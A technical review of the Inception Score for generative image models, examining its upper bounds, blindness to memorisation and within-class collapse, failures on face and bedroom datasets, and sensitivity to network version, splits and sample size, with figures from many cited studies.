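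A generator that makes only $n$ different images can score at most $n$, because the mutual information between image and label cannot exceed the entropy of the choice of image. It reaches $n$ if the images are equally common and the classifier assigns each one a different label with certainty. Twelve such images could therefore beat the 11.24 of the whole CIFAR-10 training set. Repeating them to produce the 50,000 samples used in the standard procedure would not reveal the problem, because the formula does not compare images with one another.

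Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, trained a GAN on ImageNet images shrunk to 32×32 pixels and estimated that it could make at least 100,000 visibly different images. They then scored random sets of training photographs, varying the number in each set, as if a model had memorised those photographs and could produce nothing else. A set of 32 was enough to beat the GAN on the Inception Score. Beating it on the FID, which compares generated images with real ones, took 1,024.

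The photographs were surely more realistic than the GAN's output, so they should score higher on quality. But a measure that gave much weight to variety would not give a set of 32 pictures a higher score than a set of 100,000.

They also scored a model that had memorised CIFAR-10's whole training set. It got 11.3, while a GAN trained on the same photographs got 6.49. Barratt and Sharma had warned that a model that memorised a suitable part of the training data would score extremely well, and asked researchers to publish a separate check for memorisation. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) makes the same criticism of both the Inception Score and the FID.

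A model that memorises all 50,000 training photographs has a different fault from one that memorises 32. The full set is as varied as the data, so a high score for variety is fair, but the model cannot make anything new. Gulrajani and colleagues accept that memorisation is a perfectly good solution for some uses. They also show that the difficulty of detecting it is partly inherent in any measure that works from samples. If $m$ images are enough to estimate a measure accurately, the measure can hardly distinguish a good model from a memorised set of $m^2$ of that model's images, because $m$ images drawn from the set will include few or no repeats. For 50,000 images that limit is 2.5 billion, so a weakness that appears at 32 comes from the Inception Score's own design.

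Within-class collapse matters in practice because popular training methods encourage it. Zhou and colleagues found that GANs which take the class as an input tend to collapse within classes, obviously so from the start of training. Such a model covers all the classes by design, and this accounts for the most visible part of its variety.

### Is the score mainly a measure of diversity?

Despite this, Zhou and colleagues concluded that the Inception Score works mainly as a measure of diversity. They argued that because the two entropies rise and fall together on CIFAR-10, neither means much separately, and the formula as a whole is a better guide. It rewards a set in which each image's label distribution is far from the average, so the images must differ from one another. They found no evidence that the score measures quality directly, and suggested that it seems to because models that make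 varied images usually make better ones too.

Results on a simpler dataset support this. Sajjadi and colleagues used a digit classifier to measure how evenly each of a large number of generators trained on MNIST's handwritten digits spread its labels. Across the generators, evenness had a rank correlation of 0.89 with a separate measure of how much of the real data each one covered. MNIST is an easy case, though, because the classifier's ten labels are the dataset's ten classes.

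The Inception Score measures diversity in the labels a classifier assigns to images. Sajjadi and colleagues show two GANs that collapsed to drawing only the digit 1. One drew only upright strokes and the other also drew tilted ones, but a digit classifier could not distinguish the two models.

Zhou and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 include a case where the score favoured the less varied model. To look for within-class collapse, they used Odena and colleagues' method of comparing random pairs of images from the same class with a similarity measure called MS-SSIM. Identical images get 1, so a high average means a class has little variety. The table gives the highest average among the ten classes. AC-GAN\* is a GAN with an added classifier that pushes each image towards a class, and AC-GAN\*+ trains this classifier to be unsure about generated images.

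| Model | IS | Highest within-class similarity |
|---|---|---|
| AC-GAN\* | 7.41 | 0.61 |
| AC-GAN\*, classifier's influence on the generator cut to a tenth | 7.19 | 0.35 |
| AC-GAN\*+ | 8.56 | 0.39 |
| AM-GAN, their proposed model | 8.83 | 0.36 |

They interpreted 0.61 as obvious collapse and 0.35 as no collapse. Reducing the classifier's influence removed the collapse but lowered the Inception Score. An ordinary GAN, without the classifier, scored 7.04, also below the collapsed model. The differences are small, and the collapsed model may well have made clearer images. That is a reasonable defence of the score, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the score mostly measures diversity.

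A stronger argument for using the ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 is that its labels are finer than CIFAR-10's. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has only ten labels, so ten images can score as well as the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a classifier cannot detect collapse within a class, and suggest that the ImageNet network could therefore be a good choice for CIFAR-10 after all. If a generator makes only tabbies, the ImageNet network's labels for Siamese and Persian cats go unused and the score drops.

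The AM-GAN paper reports one result that fits this. When the researchers gave the model the class as an input, its Inception Score fell from 8.83 to 8.35, while its AM Score, which uses a matched classifier, improved. They suspected slight within-class collapse because the generator's images now changed less when its random input changed. This is only a hint, because they describe the evidence as not very strict and had also altered the discriminator.

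The finer labels don't help much on real CIFAR-10 images. One image per class can score as much as 10, and the complete dataset scores 11.24, so losing all the variety within classes might lower the score by only 11%. Barratt and Sharma measured 9.74 for the real photographs using the version of the network in PyTorch, a software library. On that version, ten images, each given a different label with certainty, would score higher than all 50,000 photographs.

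Borji is harsher in his 2018 review. He lists as a flaw that the score cannot detect a model that produces only one bad kind of image, though he notes that Zhou and colleagues found the opposite. They are right on this point, since collapsed models scored low in the 2016 tests. But Borji supports his doubt with the example of a model that memorises one picture per ImageNet class. Odena and colleagues had used that example against a different measure, the network's accuracy on generated images, and it works equally well against the Inception Score. In his 2021 update, Borji makes the narrower and more accurate criticism that the score does not capture diversity within a class.

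## Faces, bedrooms and the missing comparison with real images

The formula for the Inception Score has no term for the real images that a model is supposed to imitate. This can be convenient, because anyone can score generated images without the training data. The omission does limited harm for models of ImageNet, because the Inception network learned its labels from ImageNet and the formula's ideal set, with all 1,000 labels equally common, looks roughly like the real dataset. Datasets of faces or bedrooms have a very different mix of labels, which the formula does not take into account.

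### The labels that faces get

ImageNet has no class for a face or a person. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) looked at the most likely label for each picture in FFHQ, a dataset of human faces, and for faces from a GAN trained on it. The labels were mostly accessories, such as bow tie, seat belt and mortarboard. They were studying the FID, but the Inception Score uses the same network and labels. The parts of a picture that affected the FID most were typically outside the face, where the object named by the top label would be. Pictures of cats worked better because ImageNet has several cat classes, though "washbasin" and other background labels still turned up.

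Faces differ in age, expression and bone structure, but the Inception network has no labels for any of these. The variety it detects comes largely from clothing and background. Even a perfect generator of faces should therefore get a low score.

Suppose the network is certain about every face, and that 70% of real faces get the label bow tie, 20% seat belt and 10% mortarboard. The real set scores 2.23. A generator that produces the three labels equally often scores 3, because it puts mortarboards on a third of its faces instead of a tenth. Making its faces more realistic without changing their labels would not affect the score.

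Researchers who train models on faces have noticed the problem. *Text2FaceGAN* (2019), which generates faces from written descriptions, reports a score of 1.4 ± 0.7 over five evaluations. The lowest possible score is 1, so if 0.7 is the standard deviation, at least one of the five must have scored above 2 while most were close to 1. The paper explains the low average by saying that the overall label distribution has high entropy and that every image's distribution resembles it. The score supports only the second claim. If the classifier labelled every face a bow tie with certainty, the score would also be 1, but the overall label distribution would have zero entropy. The paper also concludes, more soundly, that even a good score in some evaluation would not show that the model had produced good faces matching their descriptions.

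A new classifier for faces needs classes, but CelebA labels attributes instead. *Uncertainty in Neural Processes* (2020) therefore builds 16 classes from four attributes: male, black hair, smiling and young. With that classifier, a model can raise its score by varying people's smiles but not their glasses, and choosing four different attributes would change the score.

### Real bedrooms score below every GAN

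A low score for real images is harmless if worse images score even lower. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) trained GANs on LSUN bedrooms using four methods, each with a small and a large discriminator, and scored 25,000 images from each GAN along with real bedrooms from the test set.

| Source of the bedrooms | Discriminator | IS | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 2.36 | 2.49 |
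| MMD GAN, rational quadratic kernel | Large | 2.80 | 31.95 |
| MMD GAN, distance kernel | Large | 2.79 | 35.28 |
| WGAN-GP | Large | 3.12 | 41.39 |
| Cramér GAN | Large | 3.44 | 54.18 |
| MMD GAN, rational quadratic kernel | Small | 3.13 | 86.47 |
| MMD GAN, distance kernel | Small | 3.42 | 104.85 |
| Cramér GAN | Small | 3.46 | 122.03 |
| WGAN-GP | Small | 2.40 | 292.77 |

The real photographs have the lowest Inception Score in the table. Among the seven models other than the small WGAN-GP, a higher score tends to go with a worse FID, and the rank correlation is +0.86 when it should be close to −1. Three of the four methods got a lower Inception Score with the large discriminator, although their FID fell by more than half.

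The FID also relies on the Inception network, so it is not an independent check. But when the researchers looked at the samples themselves, they agreed with it on the main points. They found that the small WGAN-GP did not produce even reasonably good samples, and that many pictures from the best large models were hard to tell from real ones. They concluded that the Inception Score is not meaningful for this dataset.

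Barratt and Sharma suggested that the score of held-out real images is, in some sense, an upper bound on what a model can achieve. Bedrooms are a counterexample, because all eight models scored higher than the real images, which scored 2.36. The real score is also a poor target, since the model closest to it, the small WGAN-GP at 2.40, made the worst pictures.

The problem is milder with faces. On CelebA, the same researchers measured 3.76 for real photographs and between 2.61 and 2.86 for three GANs, so the score ranked real faces first. But it ranked the GANs in the reverse order of the FID. This is weak evidence because there were only three GANs, and a random ranking would be the reverse of the FID's one time in six.

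### Damaging real faces on purpose

People can always disagree about which GAN produces better images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by damaging real CelebA photographs in six ways, each at three increasing levels. A sensible measure should give a worse score each time the damage increases.

| Damage | What the researchers did | Levels |
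|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Blended each picture with random noise | 25%, 50%, 75% noise |
| Blur | Smoothed with a bell-shaped filter | Standard deviation 1, 2, 4 |
| Black rectangles | Placed five at random positions | Size 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 of the image |
| Swirl | Twisted the picture around its centre | Strength 1, 2, 4 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Turned random pixels black or white | 10%, 20%, 30% of pixels |
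| Contamination | Replaced faces with ImageNet photographs | 25%, 50%, 75% of images |

The paper also introduced the FID, and the purpose of the experiment was to compare the two measures. The FID goes up as images get worse and the Inception Score should go down, so Heusel and colleagues turned the score into a distance:

$$\mathrm{IND} = m - \mathrm{IS}$$

Here $m$ is the number of images. The subtraction never gives a negative number, because $m$ images can score at most $m$.

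The distance is zero only if every image is assigned a different label with certainty, which requires the number of images $m$ to be no larger than the number of labels. With 50,000 images and 1,000 labels, the distance cannot fall below 49,000. This scale is odd, but it only reverses the direction of the score.

The FID rose steadily with all six kinds of damage. The converted score fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell, so the damaged set scored better than the undamaged one.

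This result was only partly reproduced when *Demystifying MMD GANs* repeated the experiment. The score moved steadily in one direction for more of the six kinds of damage than Heusel and colleagues had found, and it behaved similarly on CIFAR-10. *Demystifying MMD GANs* damaged CelebA's 160,000 training images and used the 20,000 test images as the reference, whereas Heusel and colleagues damaged 50,000 random images and used the whole dataset as the reference. The change of reference can't explain the difference for the Inception Score, which doesn't use one, so the cause must be the choice or number of damaged images, or some detail of the code. The findings about noise, blur and similar damage are too sensitive to the set-up to be strong evidence on their own.

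### Replacing faces with other pictures

In the contamination test, by contrast, the failure follows from the formula. Suppose the classifier gives every face the same label with certainty, and the ImageNet photographs that replace faces are spread evenly over the 1,000 classes and labeled correctly with certainty. The conditional entropy is then zero, so the logarithm of the score equals the marginal entropy.

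If half the faces are replaced, the shared face label has 50.05% of the images and each of the other 999 labels has 0.05%. The entropy of this distribution is 4.14 nats, which gives a score of 63. A set containing only faces would score 1.

Real scores are less extreme, but the direction is the same. Let $s$ be the source of an image, either CelebA or ImageNet, and let $a$ be the share that comes from ImageNet. Since the image determines its source, the mutual information between label and image splits as it did for classes:

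$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = (1-a)\ln \mathrm{IS}_{\text{faces}} + a \ln \mathrm{IS}_{\text{ImageNet}} + I(y;s)$$

The last term measures how well the labels reveal which dataset an image came from. It is zero if the labels don't distinguish the datasets at all, and largest if the datasets share no labels. Putting in 3.76 for real CelebA faces and 63 for real ImageNet photographs gives a lower and an upper limit. The two figures come from different papers, so the limits are approximate.

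| Faces replaced | IS in the ideal case | IS estimated from real scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.8 |
| 25% | 9.8 | 7.6 to 13 |
| 50% | 63 | 15 to 31 |
| 75% | 310 | 31 to 55 |

By this estimate, a generator that produced faces a quarter of the time and ordinary ImageNet subjects the rest of the time would score at least eight times as high as a perfect face generator. Changing the sample or the code could not plausibly remove an effect that large. The contamination test is therefore probably the worst case that Heusel and colleagues had in mind, though they did not name it.

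### Mixing fake bedrooms with real ones

The equation also covers a more realistic mixture, in which the added images are a GAN's attempts at the right subject. The logarithm of the mixture's score is the weighted average of the logarithms of the two sets' scores, plus $I(y;s)$, which is never negative and grows with the difference between the labels of real and fake images. In an even mixture this term can be as large as ln 2, which would double the score. The term is larger for fakes that the network labels strangely than for fakes that it labels just like real photographs.

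Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, ran this experiment on CelebA and LSUN bedrooms. They compared 2,000 real reference images with another 2,000 images, of which a growing share came from DCGAN, an early GAN design, trained on the same data. They repeated each run with five random seeds. They computed the score from the label probabilities of ResNet-34, another ImageNet classifier, instead of the Inception network, so that every measure used the same network. They reported $1 - \mathrm{IS}/\mathrm{IS}_0$, where $\mathrm{IS}_0$ is the score of the real training data. This value should rise as fakes replace real images.

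On bedrooms, the Inception Score improved as the share of fakes in the set grew. On CelebA it did not fail in this way. This fits the scores in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, where GAN faces scored about 24% to 31% below real ones and GAN bedrooms scored above real ones, although the networks and the GANs were different. When the researchers varied the sample size, the fake bedrooms still scored better than the real ones.

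Xu and colleagues computed several other measures from the feature space of the same ResNet-34 instead of its labels. These measures compare the features of generated images with those of real ones, and they correctly got worse as fakes were added. The network's features must therefore have differed between real and fake bedrooms somewhere before the last layer.

Unlike the Inception Score, the measures that worked use features instead of labels and compare generated images with real ones. The researchers also tested a modified Inception Score that subtracts a penalty when the overall label distribution differs from that of real images, and it failed on bedrooms too. This hints that the switch to features mattered more, since a comparison with real images does not help much if it relies on labels that fit the subject badly.

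The paper's other tests had mixed results:

- The researchers sorted the images into 50 clusters and replaced one cluster after another with copies of its central image. The Inception Score got worse, as it should.
- They shifted real images by up to 4 pixels or rotated them by up to 15 degrees. The score hardly changed, which is also correct, because a slightly tilted face is still a good face.
- They removed whole clusters and filled the gaps with images from the remaining ones. The score got only slightly worse even when almost all the clusters were gone.
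- They mixed in pure noise, or images from an unrelated dataset such as CIFAR-10, in place of DCGAN images. The results resembled those of the main experiment.
- They let part of the generated set overlap with the training data. The score did not react, since it never uses the training data.

The test that removed clusters is the most worrying for anyone who uses the score on faces, because a model can stop generating most kinds of face while its images still cover the same labels. On ImageNet, clusters would tend to follow the classes, so the same loss would probably be obvious.

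The fakes all came from one GAN, and 2,000 images is far below the usual 50,000. But switching from ResNet-34 to the Inception network or to VGG, a third classifier, had little effect on the measures, so the choice of network is unlikely to explain the failure. The experiments also weaken the argument that leaving out real images saves effort. Every measure took about eight seconds for 2,000 images, mostly to run the network, and a team that has trained a model on a dataset already has real images to compare with.

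### The images with the highest scores

Better labels alone would not fix the missing comparison with real images. In the earlier example of two overlapping bell curves, from Barratt and Sharma, the classifier is the best possible one for its data, yet the best-scoring generator sends all its output to plus or minus infinity.

Less extreme generators also score higher than the real data. The real data score about 1.22 out of a possible 2, because the curves overlap and the classifier is often unsure. A generator that picks any number between −100 and 100 with equal probability scores about 1.97, even though only 5% of its output lies between −5 and 5, where 99.8% of the real data are. A single wide bell curve centred on zero also beats the real data. These generators do well because the score is high when labels are confident and evenly split between the two classes, and the classifier is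 very confident about numbers far from both curves.

Barratt and Sharma then did much the same thing with images. They started with a picture and calculated whether to increase or decrease each pixel to raise the network's probability for a chosen label. They changed every pixel by 0.001 in that direction and repeated this 100 times. They chose the next label for each new picture, going through all 1,000. Each picture ended up with one very confident label and the labels were evenly spread, which is enough for a high Inception Score.

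This procedure reached a score of 986 when it started from random noise. When it started from the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, it reached about 900, but the images looked no more natural than the GAN's originals. Real ImageNet photographs score 63 to 66. The altered images are adversarial examples, which the score's inventors had predicted would result from optimising it directly.

Few researchers would do that on purpose, but many do something related. Barratt and Sharma point out that papers commonly use the score to decide when to stop training, how to set a model's parameters and even which architecture to use. In each case, researchers train several versions and keep the one with the highest score. Some versions score well because their images are good, but others do so because their flaws happen to produce confident or unusual labels. The more versions a team tries, the more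 likely it is to pick one that scored well because of its flaws.

A team choosing among the eight bedroom models by Inception Score would pick the small Cramér GAN, which ranks seventh by FID. The model with the best FID ranks sixth by Inception Score.

Choosing models by their Inception Score optimises the score much less strongly than adjusting an image's pixels along the score's gradient. Barratt and Sharma thought the effect of selection would be significant only if the field kept optimising for the score over a long time. Within a single project, a team that also looks at its samples should catch the worst cases.

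### Face scores in 2026

Papers on faces continue to report the Inception Score. *Component-Aware Sketch-to-Image Generation Using Self-Attention Encoding and Coordinate-Preserving Fusion* (2026) presents a model that turns sketches into photographs of faces, and compares it with other models on three datasets using the Inception Score, among other measures. On one dataset an older model, Pix2PixHD, has the better Inception Score, and readers have little way of knowing whether its faces are better or the clothing in its images is more varied. An appendix to *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), however, warns that the Inception Score and the FID have known limits on datasets far from ImageNet, and gives human faces as the example.

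*Beyond the Loss Curve* (February 2026) reports an Inception Score of 6.24 ± 3.57 for generated animal faces, more than twice the maximum of 3 possible with a matched classifier. The paper does not name the classifier, but it was probably the standard Inception network.

The generator in this paper provides exact probabilities, so the researchers could calculate the mutual information between its images and the three classes, which is 1.577 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives the score an ideal three-class classifier would assign, 2.98 out of a possible 3. By this matched score, the generator is almost perfect. At least 40% of the logarithm of 6.24 must come from differences in labels within the classes, such as breeds, backgrounds and mistakes.

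The ± 3.57 is also strangely large, at 57% of the score compared with 14% for the same paper's ImageNet model. A separate model generated each of the three classes, so one possible explanation is that the images stayed in class order and some splits contained only cats or only dogs.

The researchers included the score among six measures meant to confirm that the generated images are statistically similar to the original data. Some of the others compare the two sets. In the texture check, for example, the generated images had only 56% to 69% of the real ones' pixel-level variance. But the paper gives no Inception Score for the real AFHQ photographs, so a reader cannot tell whether the generated images' 6.24 is too low, too high or about right.

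## Can the scores of two models be compared?

Researchers mostly use the Inception Score to rank models, and many of the faults described so far may not change the ranking. But the ranking is fair only if researchers score both models the same way, and useful only if it depends more on the images than on the choice of classifier.

### Three versions of the network

Barratt and Sharma scored the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs and ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with each of three versions of the Inception network, using the standard ten splits each time.

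| Version of the network | Accuracy on ImageNet | IS of CIFAR-10 photographs | IS of ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v2, TensorFlow | 75.6% | 11.24 | 63.0 |
| Inception v3, PyTorch | 77.2% | 9.74 | 63.7 |
| Inception v3, Keras | 77.7% | 10.85 | 65.9 |

The three versions classify ImageNet almost equally well, but their scores for the CIFAR-10 photographs differ by up to 1.5. The highest score is 15% above the lowest, compared with 5% for the ImageNet photographs. The TensorFlow version gives the highest score on CIFAR-10 and the lowest on ImageNet, so no fixed factor converts one version's scores into another's.

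Training on ImageNet teaches a network to label ImageNet photographs, but doesn't determine how it labels an enlarged 32-pixel image of a frog. This is probably why scores from different Inception versions vary more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Barratt and Sharma attribute the variation to small differences in the networks' weights, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because Inception v2 and v3 also have different designs and each software library may prepare the images differently.

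The spread in scores between network versions is large compared with the gains that researchers published as advances. The leading CIFAR-10 scores compiled by Zhou and colleagues include 8.09, 8.25, 8.42, 8.59 and 8.91. Each is 0.16 to 0.32 higher than the one before, and the total gain of 0.82 is little more than half the difference between two versions of the network.

Switching from the TensorFlow version to the PyTorch one lowers the score of the real photographs by 13%. If it lowered GANs' scores by the same proportion, the score of AM-GAN, the best model on the list, would fall from 8.91 to 7.72, the published score of the worst.

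A gap of 0.2 or 0.3 between two papers' scores is therefore meaningful only if both teams used the same software. The teams on the list may well have done so, since Barratt and Sharma note that papers of the time often used Inception v2. Scoring the real photographs as well is an easy way to check. In *Variational Approaches for Auto-Encoding Generative Adversarial Networks*, Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) measured 11.25 for CIFAR-10's test photographs, almost the same as the 11.24 of the 2016 test, so they probably used the same version.

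Other studies use a different scale. Stein and colleagues computed the score with a modified version of the common PyTorch code, so their results can't be compared directly with the earlier records. The difference matters most for the best models. On CIFAR-10, a score of 10 is well below the score of real photographs in the TensorFlow version but above it in the PyTorch version.

### Smaller differences between papers

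Barratt and Sharma point out that the network in the common TensorFlow code has 1,008 outputs, although ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The maximum score equals the number of outputs, so it rises from 1,000 to 1,008. The effect on ordinary images is probably small, but it depends on how much probability the network gives to the eight extra outputs.

The score also depends on how researchers crop and resize the images. For real CelebA faces, *Learning to Avoid Errors in GANs by Manipulating Input Spaces* (2017) reports a score of 3.29, with images cropped to 160×160 pixels, while *Demystifying MMD GANs* reports 3.76. Borji's 2021 review describes a study by Parmar and colleagues, who found that the resizing functions in common software libraries often introduce artefacts, and that small choices of this kind can change the FID greatly. The Inception Score needs the same resizing step, so it is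 probably sensitive to these choices too.

The scores of two models can differ because only one used class labels in training, even if both were scored the same way. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Wei, Gong et al., 2018) lists CIFAR-10 scores separately for models trained with and without labels. WGAN-GP scored 8.42 with labels and 7.86 without, and the paper's own method scored 8.81 and 8.12. Labels therefore raised the scores by 0.56 and 0.69, more than the gap between any two consecutive records.

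Wei and colleagues called their results state of the art, but their table does not include AM-GAN's score of 8.91. The best earlier score it lists is 8.59. Figures also change when papers copy them. For a model that scored 7.72, Wei and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.07, while Zhou and colleagues and Rosca and colleagues both give 0.13.

Zhou and colleagues also could not reproduce the 8.25 that Odena and colleagues had reported for their GAN. In their own set-up, they got 6.48 or 7.66 with the same method, depending on how they assigned classes to the generated images. They could not reach 8.25 with the original paper's settings either, and suspected that the paper had left out some details.

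### The number of splits

Barratt and Sharma also changed the number of splits from the standard ten while scoring the same CIFAR-10 photographs with the PyTorch network.

| Splits | Images in each | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 9.915 | 0 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 9.909 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 9.814 | 0.222 |

A team could honestly report a score of either 9.91 ± 0.002 or 9.81 ± 0.22 for the same images, depending only on a setting in the code. The difference of 0.1 between the means is more than half the typical improvement from one published record to the next.

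The score falls because the code computes the overall label distribution separately for each split. With one image per split, the overall distribution is that image's own distribution, so the KL divergence is zero and every split scores 1.

Barratt and Sharma proposed computing the overall distribution from all the images and dropping the exponential. The score is then an average over images, which stays the same however the images are divided into splits but still depends on the total number of images.

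### The number of images

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, proved that a finite sample gives too low a score on average. The conditional entropy causes no trouble, because it is a simple average over images. The marginal entropy is the entropy of an estimated distribution, and random errors in the estimate tend to make the distribution look less even than it is. They worked out the two-label case and noted that the result extends to more. For any number of labels, the expected score from $N$ images is approximately

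$$\mathbb{E}[\ln \mathrm{IS}_N] \approx \ln \mathrm{IS} - \frac{1}{2N}\sum_y \frac{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(p(y|x)\big)}{p(y)}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_x$ is the variance across images. The size of the error depends on the generator as well as on $N$, so using the same number of images for two models doesn't make the comparison fair.

If a generator spreads its images evenly over $K$ labels and the network assigns each image to one label with probability 1, the sum is $K-1$ and the logarithm of the score is too low by $(K-1)/2N$. With splits of $N = 5{,}000$ images, the score is about 0.1% too low for a generator that covers ten labels and about 10% too low for one that covers all 1,000.

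Chong and Forsyth recommend computing the score at several sample sizes $N$ between 5,000 and 50,000 images and plotting the results against $1/N$. The points lie close to a straight line, and extending the line to $1/N = 0$ gives an estimate for an unlimited number of images. They tested the method by using 50,000 images to predict the score for 100,000, and the predictions were very accurate.

Chong and Forsyth conclude that nobody should compare generators by scores from a finite sample. This is right in principle, but on CIFAR-10 the error from using a finite sample seems to be small. A straight line through Barratt and Sharma's results for one and twenty splits predicts 9.909 for two splits, which matches their measurement. The same line gives 9.92 for unlimited images and 9.87 for the standard ten splits, so the standard procedure gives a score only about 0.05 too low. Chong and Forsyth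 show that the ranking of two GANs of identical design can reverse as the number of images grows, but they ranked them by FID, not by Inception Score.

Barratt and Sharma's comparison of networks includes a score of 9.74 from the same PyTorch network with ten splits, which is 0.13 below the 9.87 that the line predicts. Some other setting probably differed between the two measurements.

Random sampling adds to these errors. Chong and Forsyth computed 50 scores for a BigGAN trained on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 new images for each. The scores averaged 8.44, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 0.17, about as large as the step from one record to the next, even though the model is the same. Averaging ten splits of 5,000 images reduces the standard deviation of the score to about 0.04, which is a good reason to generate all 50,000 images.

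Choosing the model with the best of many noisy scores inflates that model's score. Wei and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their best model with one set of 50,000 images and reporting its score on another. This corrects for luck, but not for flaws that reliably raise a model's score.

### Rankings from a matched classifier

Even with identical software and plenty of images, the ranking could depend on the choice of classifier. Rosca and colleagues tested this by training GANs on CIFAR-10 with many different settings and scoring each one twice with the same formula. One score used the standard Inception network, and the other used a matched classifier, a small network trained on CIFAR-10 that misclassifies 5.5% of the test images.

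One study found that 15% of the models in a sweep of settings were in the top half by the ImageNet-based score but in the bottom half by the matched one. Because both top halves contain the same number of models, another 15% must have been in the bottom half by the ImageNet-based score and in the top half by the matched one.

| | Top half, matched classifier | Bottom half, matched classifier |
|---|---|---|
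| Top half, ImageNet classifier | 35% | 15% |
| Bottom half, ImageNet classifier | 15% | 35% |

30% of the models are in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. This share would be 0% for identical rankings and 50% for unrelated ones, so the scores agree, but not closely. If both scores followed bell curves, 30% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.59.

The best type of model also depended on the score used. Rosca and colleagues' own design, α-GAN, had the highest ImageNet-based score, but WGAN-GP had the highest matched score and varied less between settings. Rosca and colleagues warned that the ImageNet-based score can lead to wrong conclusions about CIFAR-10.

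WGAN-GP also won by a third measure, which used a separate network trained to tell held-out real images from generated ones. That network was trained the same way as WGAN-GP's own discriminator, which may have given WGAN-GP an advantage.

Zhou and colleagues' experiments contain similar reversals. They scored every model with both the Inception Score and their matched-classifier AM Score on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset whose images they shrank to 32×32 pixels. The models in the table differ in how the discriminator uses class labels. LabelGAN's discriminator sorts images into the real classes plus one class for fakes, while the AC-GAN variants have a separate classifier. Each generated image has a target class, which they either fixed in advance or let the discriminator choose during training. LabelGAN needs no target class, but they trained it in both set-ups.

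| Dataset and target classes | Model | IS (higher is better) | AM Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, chosen during training | LabelGAN | 8.63 | 0.13 |
| | AC-GAN\*+ | 8.56 | 0.10 |
| Tiny ImageNet, chosen during training | LabelGAN | 10.82 | 1.11 |
| | AC-GAN\*+ | 10.25 | 1.04 |
| Tiny ImageNet, fixed in advance | LabelGAN | 8.62 | 1.37 |
| | AC-GAN\*+ | 8.23 | 1.20 |
| | AC-GAN\* | 7.89 | 1.01 |

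The gap of 0.07 on CIFAR-10 is within the reported standard deviations of about 0.1, so that reversal may be chance. The gaps on Tiny ImageNet are larger, and in the last group the two scores rank the three models in opposite orders. According to Zhou and colleagues, LabelGAN has a poor AM Score because its training pushes each image towards several classes at once, and the matched classifier was less certain about LabelGAN's images than about those of AC-GAN\*+.

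The full results contain 42 pairs of models across the four combinations of dataset and set-up, and the two scores rank only six of those pairs in opposite orders. Both scores put AM-GAN first in every combination. A reversal doesn't show which score is wrong, because the matched classifier can't detect collapse within a class and the ImageNet network sometimes can.

The shorter note by Zhou and colleagues gives the Inception Score further support. They tracked it alongside an earlier version of the AM Score over training on CIFAR-10 and found the two fairly consistent. This is a fairly easy test, because a generator improves from noise to recognisable pictures during training, and almost any reasonable measure will reflect that. The reversals occur in the harder task of ranking finished models of similar quality.

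### What human judges found

Human judgements can help settle such disagreements. In Stein and colleagues' study, measures based on the Inception network matched human judgements only weakly except on CIFAR-10, which is some support for using these measures on that dataset. But the CIFAR-10 models also differed more in quality than the others. People misjudged 9% of the images in the test of the worst CIFAR-10 model and 44% in the tests of the best two, compared with 9% to 30% for the face models. Guessing would give 50%.

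A measure can correlate well over a wide range and still rank similar models in the wrong order. In the same study, people misjudged 15% of images in the AC-GAN test and 17% in the WGAN-GP test, each with a standard error of about one percentage point. The published record scores of 8.25 and 8.42 came from these two methods, though Stein and colleagues may not have tested the same versions. The human results are so close that it is hard to say which model is better.

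Comparisons between families of models were less reliable. Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, fooled people most often on every dataset except faces, but the FID often ranked GANs above them. Stein and colleagues report similar results for the alternatives to the FID, and they count the Inception Score as one of these. The results support the NIPS referee's doubt about comparing different kinds of model.

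*Learning to Avoid Errors in GANs by Manipulating Input Spaces* reports only a minor correlation on CelebA and CIFAR-10 between the score and how good the images looked to the researchers, who did not use a panel of judges. One set of badly broken faces scored 2.58, not far below the 3.29 for real faces. A model that had largely collapsed scored 1.51, close to the 1.62 to 1.86 of several models that worked.

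*Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021) used human judges to compare four GANs trained on CIFAR-10 without class labels: BEGAN, WGAN-GP, ProGAN and StyleGAN. Their judgments separated StyleGAN from the other three, and the paper calls it the first of the four to make progress that people could perceive. Yet Wei and colleagues list Inception Scores of 5.62 for BEGAN and 7.86 for WGAN-GP, a gap almost three times as large as the rise from 8.09 to 8.91.

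The models behind those scores may not be the ones the judges saw. The judges may also have spotted the fakes from all three older GANs so easily that they missed a real improvement among those models. Judges who look at one image at a time also can't credit a model for variety, which may explain part of WGAN-GP's lead.

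## Scores that change the classifier or its reference

Rosca and colleagues got two different rankings of the same GANs from the same formula by changing only the classifier. If a network trained on ImageNet is unsuitable for evaluating other images, the obvious fix is to replace it. Other researchers changed what the formula compares each image with, or added information about the labels of the real data. All of these scores are still based on each image's predicted labels.

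### A classifier trained on the same data

Barratt and Sharma recommend the original Inception Score for models of ImageNet. For any other dataset, they recommend using the same formula with a classifier trained on that dataset. Rosca and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 with their small network, trained on random 24×24 crops of the images.

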